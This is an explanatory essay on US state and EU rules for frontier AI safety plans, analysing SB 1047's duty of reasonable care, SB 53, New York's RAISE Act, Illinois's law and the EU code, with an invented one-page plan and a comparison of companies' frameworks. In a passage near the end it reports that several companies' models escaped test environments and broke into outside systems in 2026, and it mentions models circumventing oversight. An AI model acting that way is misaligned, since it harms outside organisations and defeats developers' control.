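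There are two accounts of why the wording changed. Brookings suspects that opponents' misreading of the bill as demanding proof of safety helped to get the phrase removed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, said that developers would have to "certify that their AI models cannot be used to cause harm", a claim that Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, contrasts with the bill's own definition. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, says the wording changed because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and had an obvious reason to present the amendments as improvements.

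Anthropic did much to shape the August amendments. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood. It objected to letting the state sue over an inadequate plan before any harm had occurred, when nobody yet knew what an adequate plan was. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own plans and to share liability for a catastrophe if a defect in the plan had materially contributed to it.

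Anthropic accepted that developers owe a duty to people outside the company. It argued that a laptop manufacturer cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, but a developer can in principle train a model not to help, so developers should investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Anthropic criticised the phrase "reasonable assurance" and used "reasonable care" in the clause it proposed, but did not ask legislators to replace the phrase throughout the bill.

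| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, act only against companies that lack a plan, ignore it or lie about it, or that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Partly adopted: penalties required harm or imminent risk, but injunctions did not |
| Make the quality of the plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted, with three other considerations |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Adopted, but an existing agency took over some of its work |
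| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove rules requiring uniform prices for computing and models | Adopted |
| Remove identity checks on cloud computing customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | Rejected |

Senator Wiener told Lovely that he was positive about most of Anthropic's proposals but reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. After the amendments, he said they took the company's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024).

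House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's Speaker that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but that the bill's basic design still had substantial problems. OpenAI came out against the bill that month, arguing that the federal government should regulate serious AI risks.

### The four considerations

SB 1047 listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and called them "relevant but not conclusive":

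1. the quality of the developer's plan;
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
3. whether the plan and the way the developer carried it out were worse than, "comparable" to or better than those of rivals with similarly powerful models;
4. how well and how rigorously the developer investigated, recorded, assessed and managed the risk of critical harm.

Anthropic had proposed only a version of the first factor, but the June text had already included five factors similar to those in the final list. The Frontier Model Division was to consider these five when it drafted model jury instructions, which the state's Judicial Council could then have adopted or ignored. One of the five was whether following the plan more fully might have avoided the harm. The final list omits it, presumably because causation is a separate question from care.

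The considerations can conflict. In a hypothetical case, a model helps someone carry out a chemical attack, and the state sues the developer, Company A. Its safety plan was the most demanding in the industry and required two weeks of testing by outside chemists before every release. The company stopped the tests after eight days because a rival was about to launch a competing model, though it documented everything up to that point. The quality of the plan counts in Company A's favour, but its failure to follow the plan counts against it. The comparison with competitors is mixed because Company A had a better plan but may not have implemented it better than they implemented theirs. The rigour of its investigation depends on what eight days of testing could reveal.

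Company B promises two days of testing by its own staff and does exactly that. It has followed its plan, but the plan is poor and inferior to Company A's, and two days of in-house testing is not much of an investigation. Company A tested more but broke a promise. The bill did not say how much weight each consideration should get, so a jury would have had to decide which company's failing was worse.

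A separate clause would have required developers to implement their plans as written, so the Attorney General could also have accused Company A of a violation without proving a lack of care. To reduce that risk, a company might have promised eight days of testing instead of fourteen. The first and third considerations discouraged this, because a weaker plan would have counted against the company if it had to show that it had taken reasonable care.

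None of the four factors mentions the burden of a precaution or the benefits of releasing a model, which matter in Hand's formula. A developer could still have raised both, because the bill did not make the list exclusive.

### Penalties and injunctions

Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking its safety duties. A person injured by a model would have had to rely on the general law of negligence, which the bill left in place.

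The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The state could collect the penalty only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This test was easier to meet than the definition of critical harm, because one death would have been enough. *Guide to SB 1047*, a close reading of the bill by the blogger thezvi, describes the fines as applying after a critical harm, but the text did not require one.

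The penalty would have been a weak deterrent by itself. Take again the invented test that costs $20 million and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. By running it, the developer would avoid an expected penalty of

0.005 × $10 million = $50,000.

The Attorney General could also have recovered damages, including punitive damages, which could have been far larger than the civil penalties. To make damages harder to avoid, the bill would have voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers in exchange for access to a model. A court would also have had to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would have hindered the recovery of damages. A developer could not have escaped liability by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no assets, but the rule would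 not have helped victims if the whole group had too little money to pay.

Under the bill, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, whether or not there was any harm. If a developer published no plan, for example, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order it to write one. The bill limited civil penalties to cases where critical harm was imminent or had already occurred, and Brookings is wrong to say that this limit applied to every suit by the Attorney General.

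In its August letter, Anthropic complained that this power was still "a vector for overreach". Calvin replies in effect that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. If so, the Attorney General could probably have stopped the release of a model that could help people make weapons, but probably couldn't have obtained an order over a minor gap in a plan.

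### Objections to the duty

In August 2024 a coalition of industry groups that included the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) called the bill vague. It objected to a duty of "reasonable care" over speculative weapons risks and complained that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to cover automated phishing campaigns. The phishing example is weak, because a campaign would have counted only if it led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A better example would have been the definition's last clause, which covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity and which Anthropic had asked legislators to delete.

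Defenders of the reasonable care standard usually say that everyone already lives with it, and that SB 1047 made it more definite by listing considerations. The bill also told developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from NIST and other standards bodies. The defenders' argument works for lawsuits after an injury, but less well for audits. Anthropic pointed out that auditors would have had to check compliance with every requirement, including the duty of reasonable care. An auditor would have had to decide each year whether a company's precautions were sufficient, with no accident to examine and no earlier verdicts to follow. The Government Operations Agency was to issue binding rules for auditors, and much would have depended on how clear those rules were.

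SB 1047's supporters did not deny that its duty of reasonable care overlapped with existing law. The *Section-By-Section Summary* says that developers "already have liability for failing to take reasonable care" and that the bill would make the law clearer. The bill itself refers to "the developer's duty to take reasonable care" as if the duty already existed. This overlap undercuts the complaint about vagueness, because merely repeating existing law would not make it vaguer.

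SB 1047 would have gone further than ordinary negligence law, under which nobody can claim compensation until someone has been injured. The bill's duty would have applied before training, and the state could have sued, so enforcement would not have depended on victims with the money and patience to bring a case. The bill also addressed gaps in negligence law on crimes by other people and purely financial loss. It expressly covered harm that a model "materially enabled", and it included $500 million of "damage" from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure but did not say that the damage had to be physical.

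thezvi considers publicity the bill's main contribution. Companies would have had to publish their plans and audit reports, with redactions, and outsiders could have criticised a bad plan before anything went wrong.

A more serious worry is that a reasonable care standard requires little when the whole industry is careless. The third consideration was how each plan compared with those of similar developers. If every developer tested for two days, two days would have been "comparable". Anthropic expected best practices to emerge from the companies' own plans, so to a large extent the companies would have set the standard by which courts judged them. They could have kept that standard low without any agreement if each had declined to promise more than the others.

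The bill had some protection against this, because the comparison was not conclusive and the other three considerations did not depend on what competitors did. A court could also have followed *The T. J. Hooper* and held that the whole industry had lagged behind. But a jury that can't measure the risk will find it much easier to compare companies than to judge quality in the abstract. The comparison would also have been least useful for the most advanced model, whose developer might have had no comparable competitor. The objection is partly right, because the bill would have put more pressure on the worst developer than on the industry as a whole.

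The dispute over open models began with the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that this "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, because a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The June text was ambiguous about whether the requirement covered those copies. The final text limited it to models and copies that the developer controlled, so this version of the objection no longer applied.

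The duty of care was a harder problem. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intends harm, not with a developer who cannot block every misuse. Under the June text, responsibility for a modified model passed to whoever modified it only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing that made a model subject to the bill. The committee's analysis expressed doubt that the original developer could guarantee safety up to that point. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). It also cited a statement by OpenAI that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the leaked training figure.

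The August amendments helped, because reasonable care does not require a developer to guarantee anything. They also added a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, and anyone who spent less had no obligations. There seems to be a small drafting error here. Read literally, the definition of a modified copy included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so copies fine-tuned for less would have fallen outside it. The error might not have mattered, since the developer's original model would still have "materially enabled" any harm such a copy caused.

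Brookings reports that committed people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and accepts that a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model openly. If a model could give real help with mass murder without its safeguards, reasonable care might well have meant not publishing the weights. The objection is correct about such models, but a law against catastrophic harm could hardly have exempted them. Brookings also notes that existing negligence law may already lead to the same result.

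### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate passed it 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), according to press releases from Wiener's office. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". He was objecting to the bill's focus on "the most expensive and large-scale models", not predicting that companies would write impressive plans and remain unsafe. He thought that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, or more so.

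He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He did not criticise the duty of reasonable care or the idea of a written plan. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

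In a post on the veto, thezvi answers that a general model can be used for almost anything once it is available, so rules about particular uses would not prevent a catastrophe. He also doubts that Newsom gave his real reason, because a bill covering smaller models would have met even more opposition. He thinks industry lobbying, Newsom's political ambitions or worries about innovation are more likely explanations.

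Newsom's veto message isn't enough to establish his motives, but what he did next supports the doubt about his stated reasons. A year later he signed SB 53, which leaves out small models, as SB 1047 did. It also leaves out the duty of reasonable care, though his veto message had not objected to that duty.

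## How little a written safety plan may contain

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tested SB 1047's definition of a safety plan by inventing a terrible plan. It began "Lol we're Meta, we laugh at your safety and security" and said Meta only had to laugh before each release. He concluded that the plan would "absolutely count" as a safety and security protocol because it required Meta to follow it, but that it would not meet the requirements of the bill's next section.

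His joke separates the question of whether a document is a safety plan at all from the question of whether the plan is good enough. SB 1047's final text addressed the first question by defining a plan as documented technical and organisational protocols that met two conditions. The developer had to use the protocols to manage the risks of its models across their life cycle, and the protocols had to make compliance a condition of training, operating or possessing a model, or of giving anyone else access to it.

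Mowshowitz is probably too quick to accept that the joke plan would have met the conditions. A court could have rejected it under the first condition, because laughing at a risk is not a way of managing it. But the word "manage" requires little. In a sense, a company manages a risk if its chief executive considers it and accepts it. If Meta had written that its chief executive would consider the risks of each model, and that nobody could train, use or release one without the chief executive's approval, the plan would have met both conditions while promising hardly more safety than the joke.

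### SB 1047's nine content rules

The second question, whether the plan was good enough, came up in the bill's next section. It required a plan to:

1. specify protections and procedures that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care "if successfully implemented";
2. state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them;
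3. identify a testing procedure that took reasonable care to find out whether the model, or a modified copy of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
4. describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of changes after training, such as fine-tuning or giving the model new tools;
5. describe in detail how the tests dealt with the possibility of someone using the model to make such changes, or to build another covered model, in a dangerous way;
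6. describe in detail how the developer would fulfil its obligations under the law;
7. describe in detail how it intended to implement the required safeguards;
8. describe in detail when it would shut its models down;
9. describe in detail how it could change the plan.

Only the rules on protections and on testing set a standard of safety, and both took that standard from reasonable care. The rule about third parties concerned form, meaning whether outsiders could check that a company had kept its promises. Meta's joke plan would have done well under that rule, because anybody at the launch could have checked whether the company laughed. No outsider could have checked a promise of "strong precautions against biological misuse", though it sounds far better. The bill needed the standard of care to stop companies from making precise promises about trivial things, and the rule on form to stop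 them from making grand promises that nobody could check.

The phrase "if successfully implemented" left some room for evasion. A company's plan might rely on a filter to block every request for help with a weapon. No filter catches everything, but the company could argue that the bill told courts to assume this one would, and that the plan therefore showed enough care. A more sensible reading is that "implemented" meant installing and running the filter, so a court would still ask whether a careful company would have relied on it.

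### A one-page plan

No company with a legal department would publish the joke, so a more realistic example is useful. Company C is an invented developer with a model above the 10^26 threshold and annual revenue of $2 billion. It publishes a single page, headed "Frontier AI Framework":

1. **Standards.** We read national and international standards and follow other developers' practices, and we adopt what we find useful.
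2. **Thresholds.** A model needs further review if our chief executive believes it could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. **Mitigations.** We then apply the mitigations that the chief executive considers appropriate.
4. **Decisions.** The chief executive considers the assessment and the mitigations before we release a model or use it extensively ourselves.
5. **Outside assessors.** We do not use any.
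6. **Updates.** We review this page once a year. We treat a model as substantially modified when we give it a new name.
7. **Security.** We protect unreleased model weights with passwords and access controls.
8. **Incidents.** Employees report critical safety incidents to the chief executive, who decides how to respond.
9. **Governance.** The chief executive is responsible for carrying out this page.
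10. **Internal use.** We assess internal use in the same way as release, including the risk of a model getting around our oversight.

Under the page's last line, Company C may train, operate, possess or share any frontier model only if it complies with the page. In this example, Company C does everything on the page and nothing more. The conclusions below are interpretations of the laws' wording, and no court ruling supports them.

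The page would have counted as a plan under SB 1047, because it sets up a procedure for dealing with risk and its last line makes that procedure compulsory, but it would have failed nearly all the content rules. It names no protection against misuse and leaves everything to one person's belief, which a careful company would not do if its model might help somebody make a nerve agent. It identifies no test, so it would have failed the rule on testing and both rules on how the tests cover modified models. It also does not mention shutting a model down. It gives each matter one sentence, which is not a description "in detail", and it provides for an annual review but omits who may change the page and how.

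The page would have done a little better on the rule about third parties. An outsider with access to the company could check whether it used passwords and whether the chief executive had made a decision about each release. But nobody could check whether the company had adopted every standard it found "useful" or applied every mitigation the chief executive considered "appropriate".

### SB 53's ten matters

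The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists more subjects than SB 1047 but requires much less on each. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The table compares each with Company C's page.

| Matter the framework must address | Company C's approach | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices | Adopts what it finds useful | Passes |
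| Defining and assessing thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Relies on the chief executive's belief | Doubtful, because a belief is hardly a threshold |
| Applying mitigations based on those assessments | Applies what the chief executive considers appropriate | Probably passes, though the page names no mitigation |
| Reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of mitigations when deciding on release or extensive internal use | The chief executive considers both | Passes |
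| Using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations | Uses none | Probably passes, if a refusal counts as an approach |
| Updating the framework, including any criteria that trigger updates and how the developer decides that a modified model needs new disclosures | Annual review; a new name marks a modified model | Probably passes |
| Securing unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders | Passwords and access controls | Passes |
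| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Employees report them and the chief executive responds | Doubtful, because the page does not explain how anyone would spot an incident |
| Governing the company so that it carries out these processes | The chief executive is responsible | Probably passes, though nobody checks on the chief executive |
| Assessing and managing risk from internal use, including a model getting around oversight | Same procedure as for release | Probably passes |

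Company C could easily fix both doubtful entries. On incidents, it could add that a security team reads the system logs every week. On thresholds, it could write that a model needs review once it can design, make and release a new pathogen with no human help. That is a real threshold that a tester could apply, but a model could help a terrorist kill thousands of people long before reaching it. California's Attorney General could reasonably object that the law calls for thresholds that identify models whose capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk", and that this one would miss most of them. The company would reply that the law refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and leaves the choice to it.

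SB 53 requires developers to describe how they approach ten matters, and whether it sets any minimum standard depends largely on the the word "approaches". A company that does very little about outside testing can still truthfully describe its approach to it. SB 1047, by the same senator, had required protections that would amount to reasonable care, and six of its rules required detail. SB 53's list of ten matters has neither requirement. Another clause encourages, but expressly does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in what they disclose about each new model. A California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 called it a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to ensure safety.

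A judge might still find grounds in the statute's text to reject a page that contained only headings. SB 53's definition of a framework covers assessing and mitigating risks, whereas SB 1047's mentioned only managing them. Meta's joke plan would therefore fail SB 53's definition more clearly, since laughter neither assesses nor reduces a risk. Reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" makes little sense unless the developer has some idea of what would be adequate. The legislature also found that not all of developers' voluntary reporting was "consistent and sufficient", and called for "standardized" and "objective" reporting.

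The definition and the findings give the argument only limited support. The definition requires some procedure for mitigating risk but not an effective one, and findings impose no duties. SB 53 seems to require a developer to have some procedure for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk and to address all ten matters truthfully. It does not require the plan to be adequate. Company C's page, with the two repairs, would probably comply.

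The law does put some indirect pressure on Company C. Whenever a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Company C would have to disclose, where customers, journalists and employees could read it, that its chief executive believed the model was safe and that nobody outside the company had evaluated it. The pressure is weaker for models that the company only uses itself. For these, the developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, and Company C might have little to summarise.

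### New York and Illinois

New York's June 2025 version of the RAISE Act included a standard of quality in its definition of a safety plan, so Company C's page would not have qualified as one. A plan had to describe reasonable protections and procedures that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if the developer implemented them successfully. It also had to describe the testing procedure in detail and designate senior staff to ensure compliance. Company C makes its chief executive responsible, but its page identifies no tests and no protection beyond basic security for the weights.

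The June text also required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place, and it banned the release of unreasonably risky models however good the developer's plan was. Even if Company C had published excellent procedures, it would still have broken the law by releasing a model that gave customers working instructions for a nerve agent.

The March 2026 amendment dropped that ban and modelled the definition of a plan on SB 53's, so Company C's page should fare about as well in New York as in California, although small differences in wording could matter for a plan this thin. The amended act is more specific about the subjects a plan must cover. But the amendment removed "reasonable protections", a vague phrase that still gave a court some basis for calling a plan too weak, and put nothing in its place.

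Illinois made the same choice. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version from May, lists the same ten matters in almost identical words and again requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" them. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the enacted law generally tracks the California and New York regimes. When the Illinois plan requirement begins in 2028, Company C's page would probably satisfy it too, with the same two repairs.

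Illinois will also require an annual audit, but an auditor checking compliance with an undemanding law has little to object to. Under the May text, auditors assess whether the developer has substantially complied and give their view of its internal controls. An auditor could usefully report that everything at Company C depends on one person, but that would not show that the page falls short of the law's requirements.

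### The European code

The European Union asks for considerably more in writing. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

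The code's safety and security chapter also begins with a written framework. A signatory must consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, it must define measurable tiers of risk, usually based on what a model can do, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. It must explain why it considers a given level of risk acceptable and leave a safety margin. It also commits not to go ahead with a model unless the risks are acceptable.

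Company C's page fails these requirements in several ways. The chief executive's belief is not a measurable tier, and the page gives no reason for treating any risk as acceptable. It also contains nothing that would stop a release. The company's refusal to use outside assessors would breach the code in most cases, because the code calls for independent evaluation unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Passwords would not be enough either, because a signatory has to specify which attackers its security is meant to withstand.

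Even so, the code does not set the level of safety. A signatory chooses its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable, so Company C could set its first serious tier very high. But it would have to give reasons to the Commission's AI Office, which can ask for changes. The absurd pathogen threshold would be hard to justify because the company would have to explain why less capable models are safe. SB 53 requires a justification only when a developer materially changes its framework, not when it first writes one.

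### Redactions

A developer can sometimes black out parts of the plan it publishes. SB 1047 would have allowed this only where it was "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets, or information that state or federal law made confidential. The Attorney General could have seen the full version on request.

SB 53 lets a developer make redactions "necessary" to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. The redaction clause does not entitle the Attorney General to see that text on request, so the state would presumably have to obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit. The May version of the Illinois bill copied California's clause but gave the independent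 auditor access to the unredacted documents.

There are good reasons for some of these exceptions. Suppose a company tests its models with 200 questions about making nerve agents, and lists the questions in its plan. Publishing the list would help a poisoner see which steps matter. It would also ruin the test, because the questions could end up in the training data of later models, which might then answer from memory. The company could black out the questions and still publish the number of questions, the pass mark and the question writers' qualifications. Readers could then learn a good deal about how serious the test was, but they would learn very little if the company also blacked out the pass mark as a trade secret.

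The redaction rules hardly matter for Company C, because its page contains no secrets. More generally, such rules protect the public only when another rule requires the developer to write down sensitive details. Under SB 53, a developer can leave a sensitive detail out of its framework instead of writing it down and redacting it, and then it does not have to explain the omission to anyone. SB 1047 made that harder by requiring detailed descriptions.

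Under the European code, signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks. They publish summaries, with sensitive information removed, only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Regulators may therefore see much more in Europe than in California, while the public may see less.

### Arguments for leaving the content open

The usual argument for an open list is that AI changes faster than statutes. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, and points out that companies have technical knowledge regulators may lack.

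If California had passed a law in 2024 requiring every developer to give its models a particular biology exam and withhold any model that scored above 80%, nearly all leading models might have exceeded that score within two years. The state would then have had to ban them all, including those with good safeguards, or stop enforcing the rule. A developer that had invented a better test would still have had to spend time on the old one. Under SB 53, it could switch to the better test and publish the change with a justification.

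There is also little settled science to put into a statute. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench policies that do not work, while acting too late may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to reduce the dilemma. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, government bodies check the companies' claims, and later laws can draw on what everyone has learned. On this view, an undemanding plan requirement is partly a way to collect information. That is a fair defence, but it depends on the plans containing information, and a legislator would learn almost nothing about how to test a model from Company C's page.

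Open lists have also fared better politically. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the heaviest state proposals for frontier models failed to gain traction while more moderate ones became law. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act were among the heavier proposals. A legislator might reasonably prefer an open list that passes to a strict standard that doesn't, especially if she expects to strengthen the law later.

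### Arguments for a minimum

The case for requiring minimum content starts from the fact that developers write their own plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts that the companies have the deepest expertise and should inform the rules. But it argues that those who stand to gain from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them, and that developers have backslid on safety over the past year.

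Vague plans are also hard for regulators to use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which studied twelve companies' plans, concludes that discretionary language limits what a regulator can verify. A company that puts off specifying its thresholds or safeguards also limits what anyone can assess before the danger arrives. Company C's page has both faults, because it lets the chief executive decide which mitigations are "appropriate" and doesn't specify them in advance.

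Opinion moved towards minimum requirements for safety plans during 2026, after several companies' models had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

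This episode offers support to both sides. SB 53 already requires a framework to address internal use and models that circumvent oversight, but a company can satisfy that with a sentence as empty as Company C's. A specific rule on monitoring would have required more. But a legislature that wrote a detailed list of safeguards in 2025 might well have left out the monitoring that OpenAI was asking for a year later. A minimum would need regular revision, probably by an agency, since legislatures are slow to amend statutes.

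On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts propose that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified procedures for containing a dangerous model and shutting it down. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, describes these as recommendations for legislation, so they do not yet bind anyone. If the legislature adopted them, a company could no longer choose the level of safety in its own framework, and Company C's page would very likely be unlawful.

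Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved in the same direction. In 2024 the company wanted developers to write their own plans and courts to judge the results. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on November 30, 2026, he outlined possible federal legislation with mandatory safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments before training or internal deployment. Anthropic already spends heavily on such work and would probably find the rules easier to meet than a newer competitor. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support the rules, but it doesn't make the thresholds a bad idea.

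### How much detail to ask for

*Trust but Verify* was published after SB 53's first anniversary and before these proposals. In it, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be as one of the design choices California makes at the start of implementation, and they expect these early choices to shape how the state manages risk for years. They want to combine flexibility for companies with independent accountability. Since then, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California agency that receives companies' incident reports. All three organizations have a stake in how detailed frameworks must be.

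A safety plan has to be detailed enough to check, even if the law leaves the choice of safeguards entirely to the company, because a government body cannot verify a claim that the company has not made. If Company C wrote that it tests every model for help with nerve agents, and gave the method and the result that would delay a release, an official could ask for the records and compare them with the plan. The official could not do this if the plan promised only "the mitigations that the chief executive considers appropriate".

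SB 1047's rule on form shows how a legislature could put this into law without prescribing any technology. A law could require each framework to name the tests the company runs, the result that triggers a safeguard, the safeguard, and when the company would not release a model. Company C would then have to replace its sentence on thresholds with something like this: "Two outside chemists spend ten days trying to obtain a usable route to a nerve agent. If they succeed, we do not release the model until we have fixed the problem and they have failed in a second attempt." The company could change the test whenever a better one appeared, so the rule would not go out of date the way the biology exam did.

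Such a rule would not have stopped Company C from choosing a bad test. The company could have one junior employee test the model for an afternoon, describe the test precisely, and comply. The added detail would at least make the weakness visible, because a regulator, customer or jury could compare that afternoon with a competitor's ten days of testing. To prohibit such a weak test, a legislature would have to set a standard of adequacy, either a general one such as reasonable care or a specific one that an agency keeps up to date.

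Requiring detail also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. SB 1047 had the same drawback. A rule that every plan must be specific would prevent the vaguest wording, but Company C could still respond by promising two days of testing.

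## What companies' published plans say

Large developers' published plans are much fuller than Company C's invented page. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's plans are each about twenty pages long and describe in some detail what a dangerous model could do. They are less definite about what the company would then have to do and who would decide.

### Legal plans and voluntary plans

Anthropic was the first major developer to set out a plan for complying with SB 53, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage by a model or loss of control over one. Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since 2023, as a voluntary policy that may go further than the law or differ from it.

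OpenAI made the same division in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its plan under SB 53 and the public summary of its plan under the European code. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

SB 53 penalises a large developer for not following its frontier AI framework, so California may find it hard to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy. The distinction is somewhat less clear for OpenAI, because the framework SB 53 requires it to publish refers readers to its voluntary policy for details of how it governs releases.

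Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its plan in April 2026. Meta and xAI have also published plans and updated them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies. Four companies in the index (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had no published plan when the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026.

### Five points compared

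| Company | Does it state risk thresholds? | Does each threshold trigger a definite action? | When does development stop? | Who decides? | Do outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, but mostly without numbers | Partly; it is unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards | It would consider a pause, depending on competitors | It has a Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, both its compliance with procedures and its risk reports |
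| OpenAI | Yes, three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; none for manipulation | No, because no tier has its own safeguards | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable; no stated trigger for stopping development | A Safety Advisory Group advises, and leadership can overrule it | Optional for risk assessments, regular for information security |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, but without numbers | Mostly, with exceptions | No release without internal approval; further development requires only adequate security | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Only "as needed" or "where appropriate" |
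| Meta | It describes threats, but reviewers found its thresholds undisclosed | Hard to tell without the thresholds | Reviewers found that it had weakened its commitment to pause | The board has no power over releases | No audit mechanism |
| xAI | Some | No | No procedure links thresholds to release decisions | Nobody specified | No audit or oversight body |

The rows for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are based on the companies' own plans, except for the point about OpenAI's leadership, which comes from the Future of Life Institute. The other three rows are based on the institute's expert reviewers. xAI's row may be out of date, because *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the company issued another version of its plan in June 2026. Microsoft and Amazon also have plans. The 2025 versions of both include capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,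 a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

Under OpenAI's plan, a model that can guide a novice through making a known nerve agent would be in Tier 2 for weapons. A model reaches this tier if it gives real help to someone with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI first runs tests with pass marks set in advance. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. It may then bring in human experts, and it makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. OpenAI also reports having treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were, which is a sensible precaution.

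The plan is much vaguer about the next step. It requires OpenAI to apply "appropriate" safeguards and forbids releasing the model if the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels", but it defines neither phrase. It also doesn't specify what OpenAI would do differently at Tier 3, where a model could help an expert develop a new kind of biological weapon.

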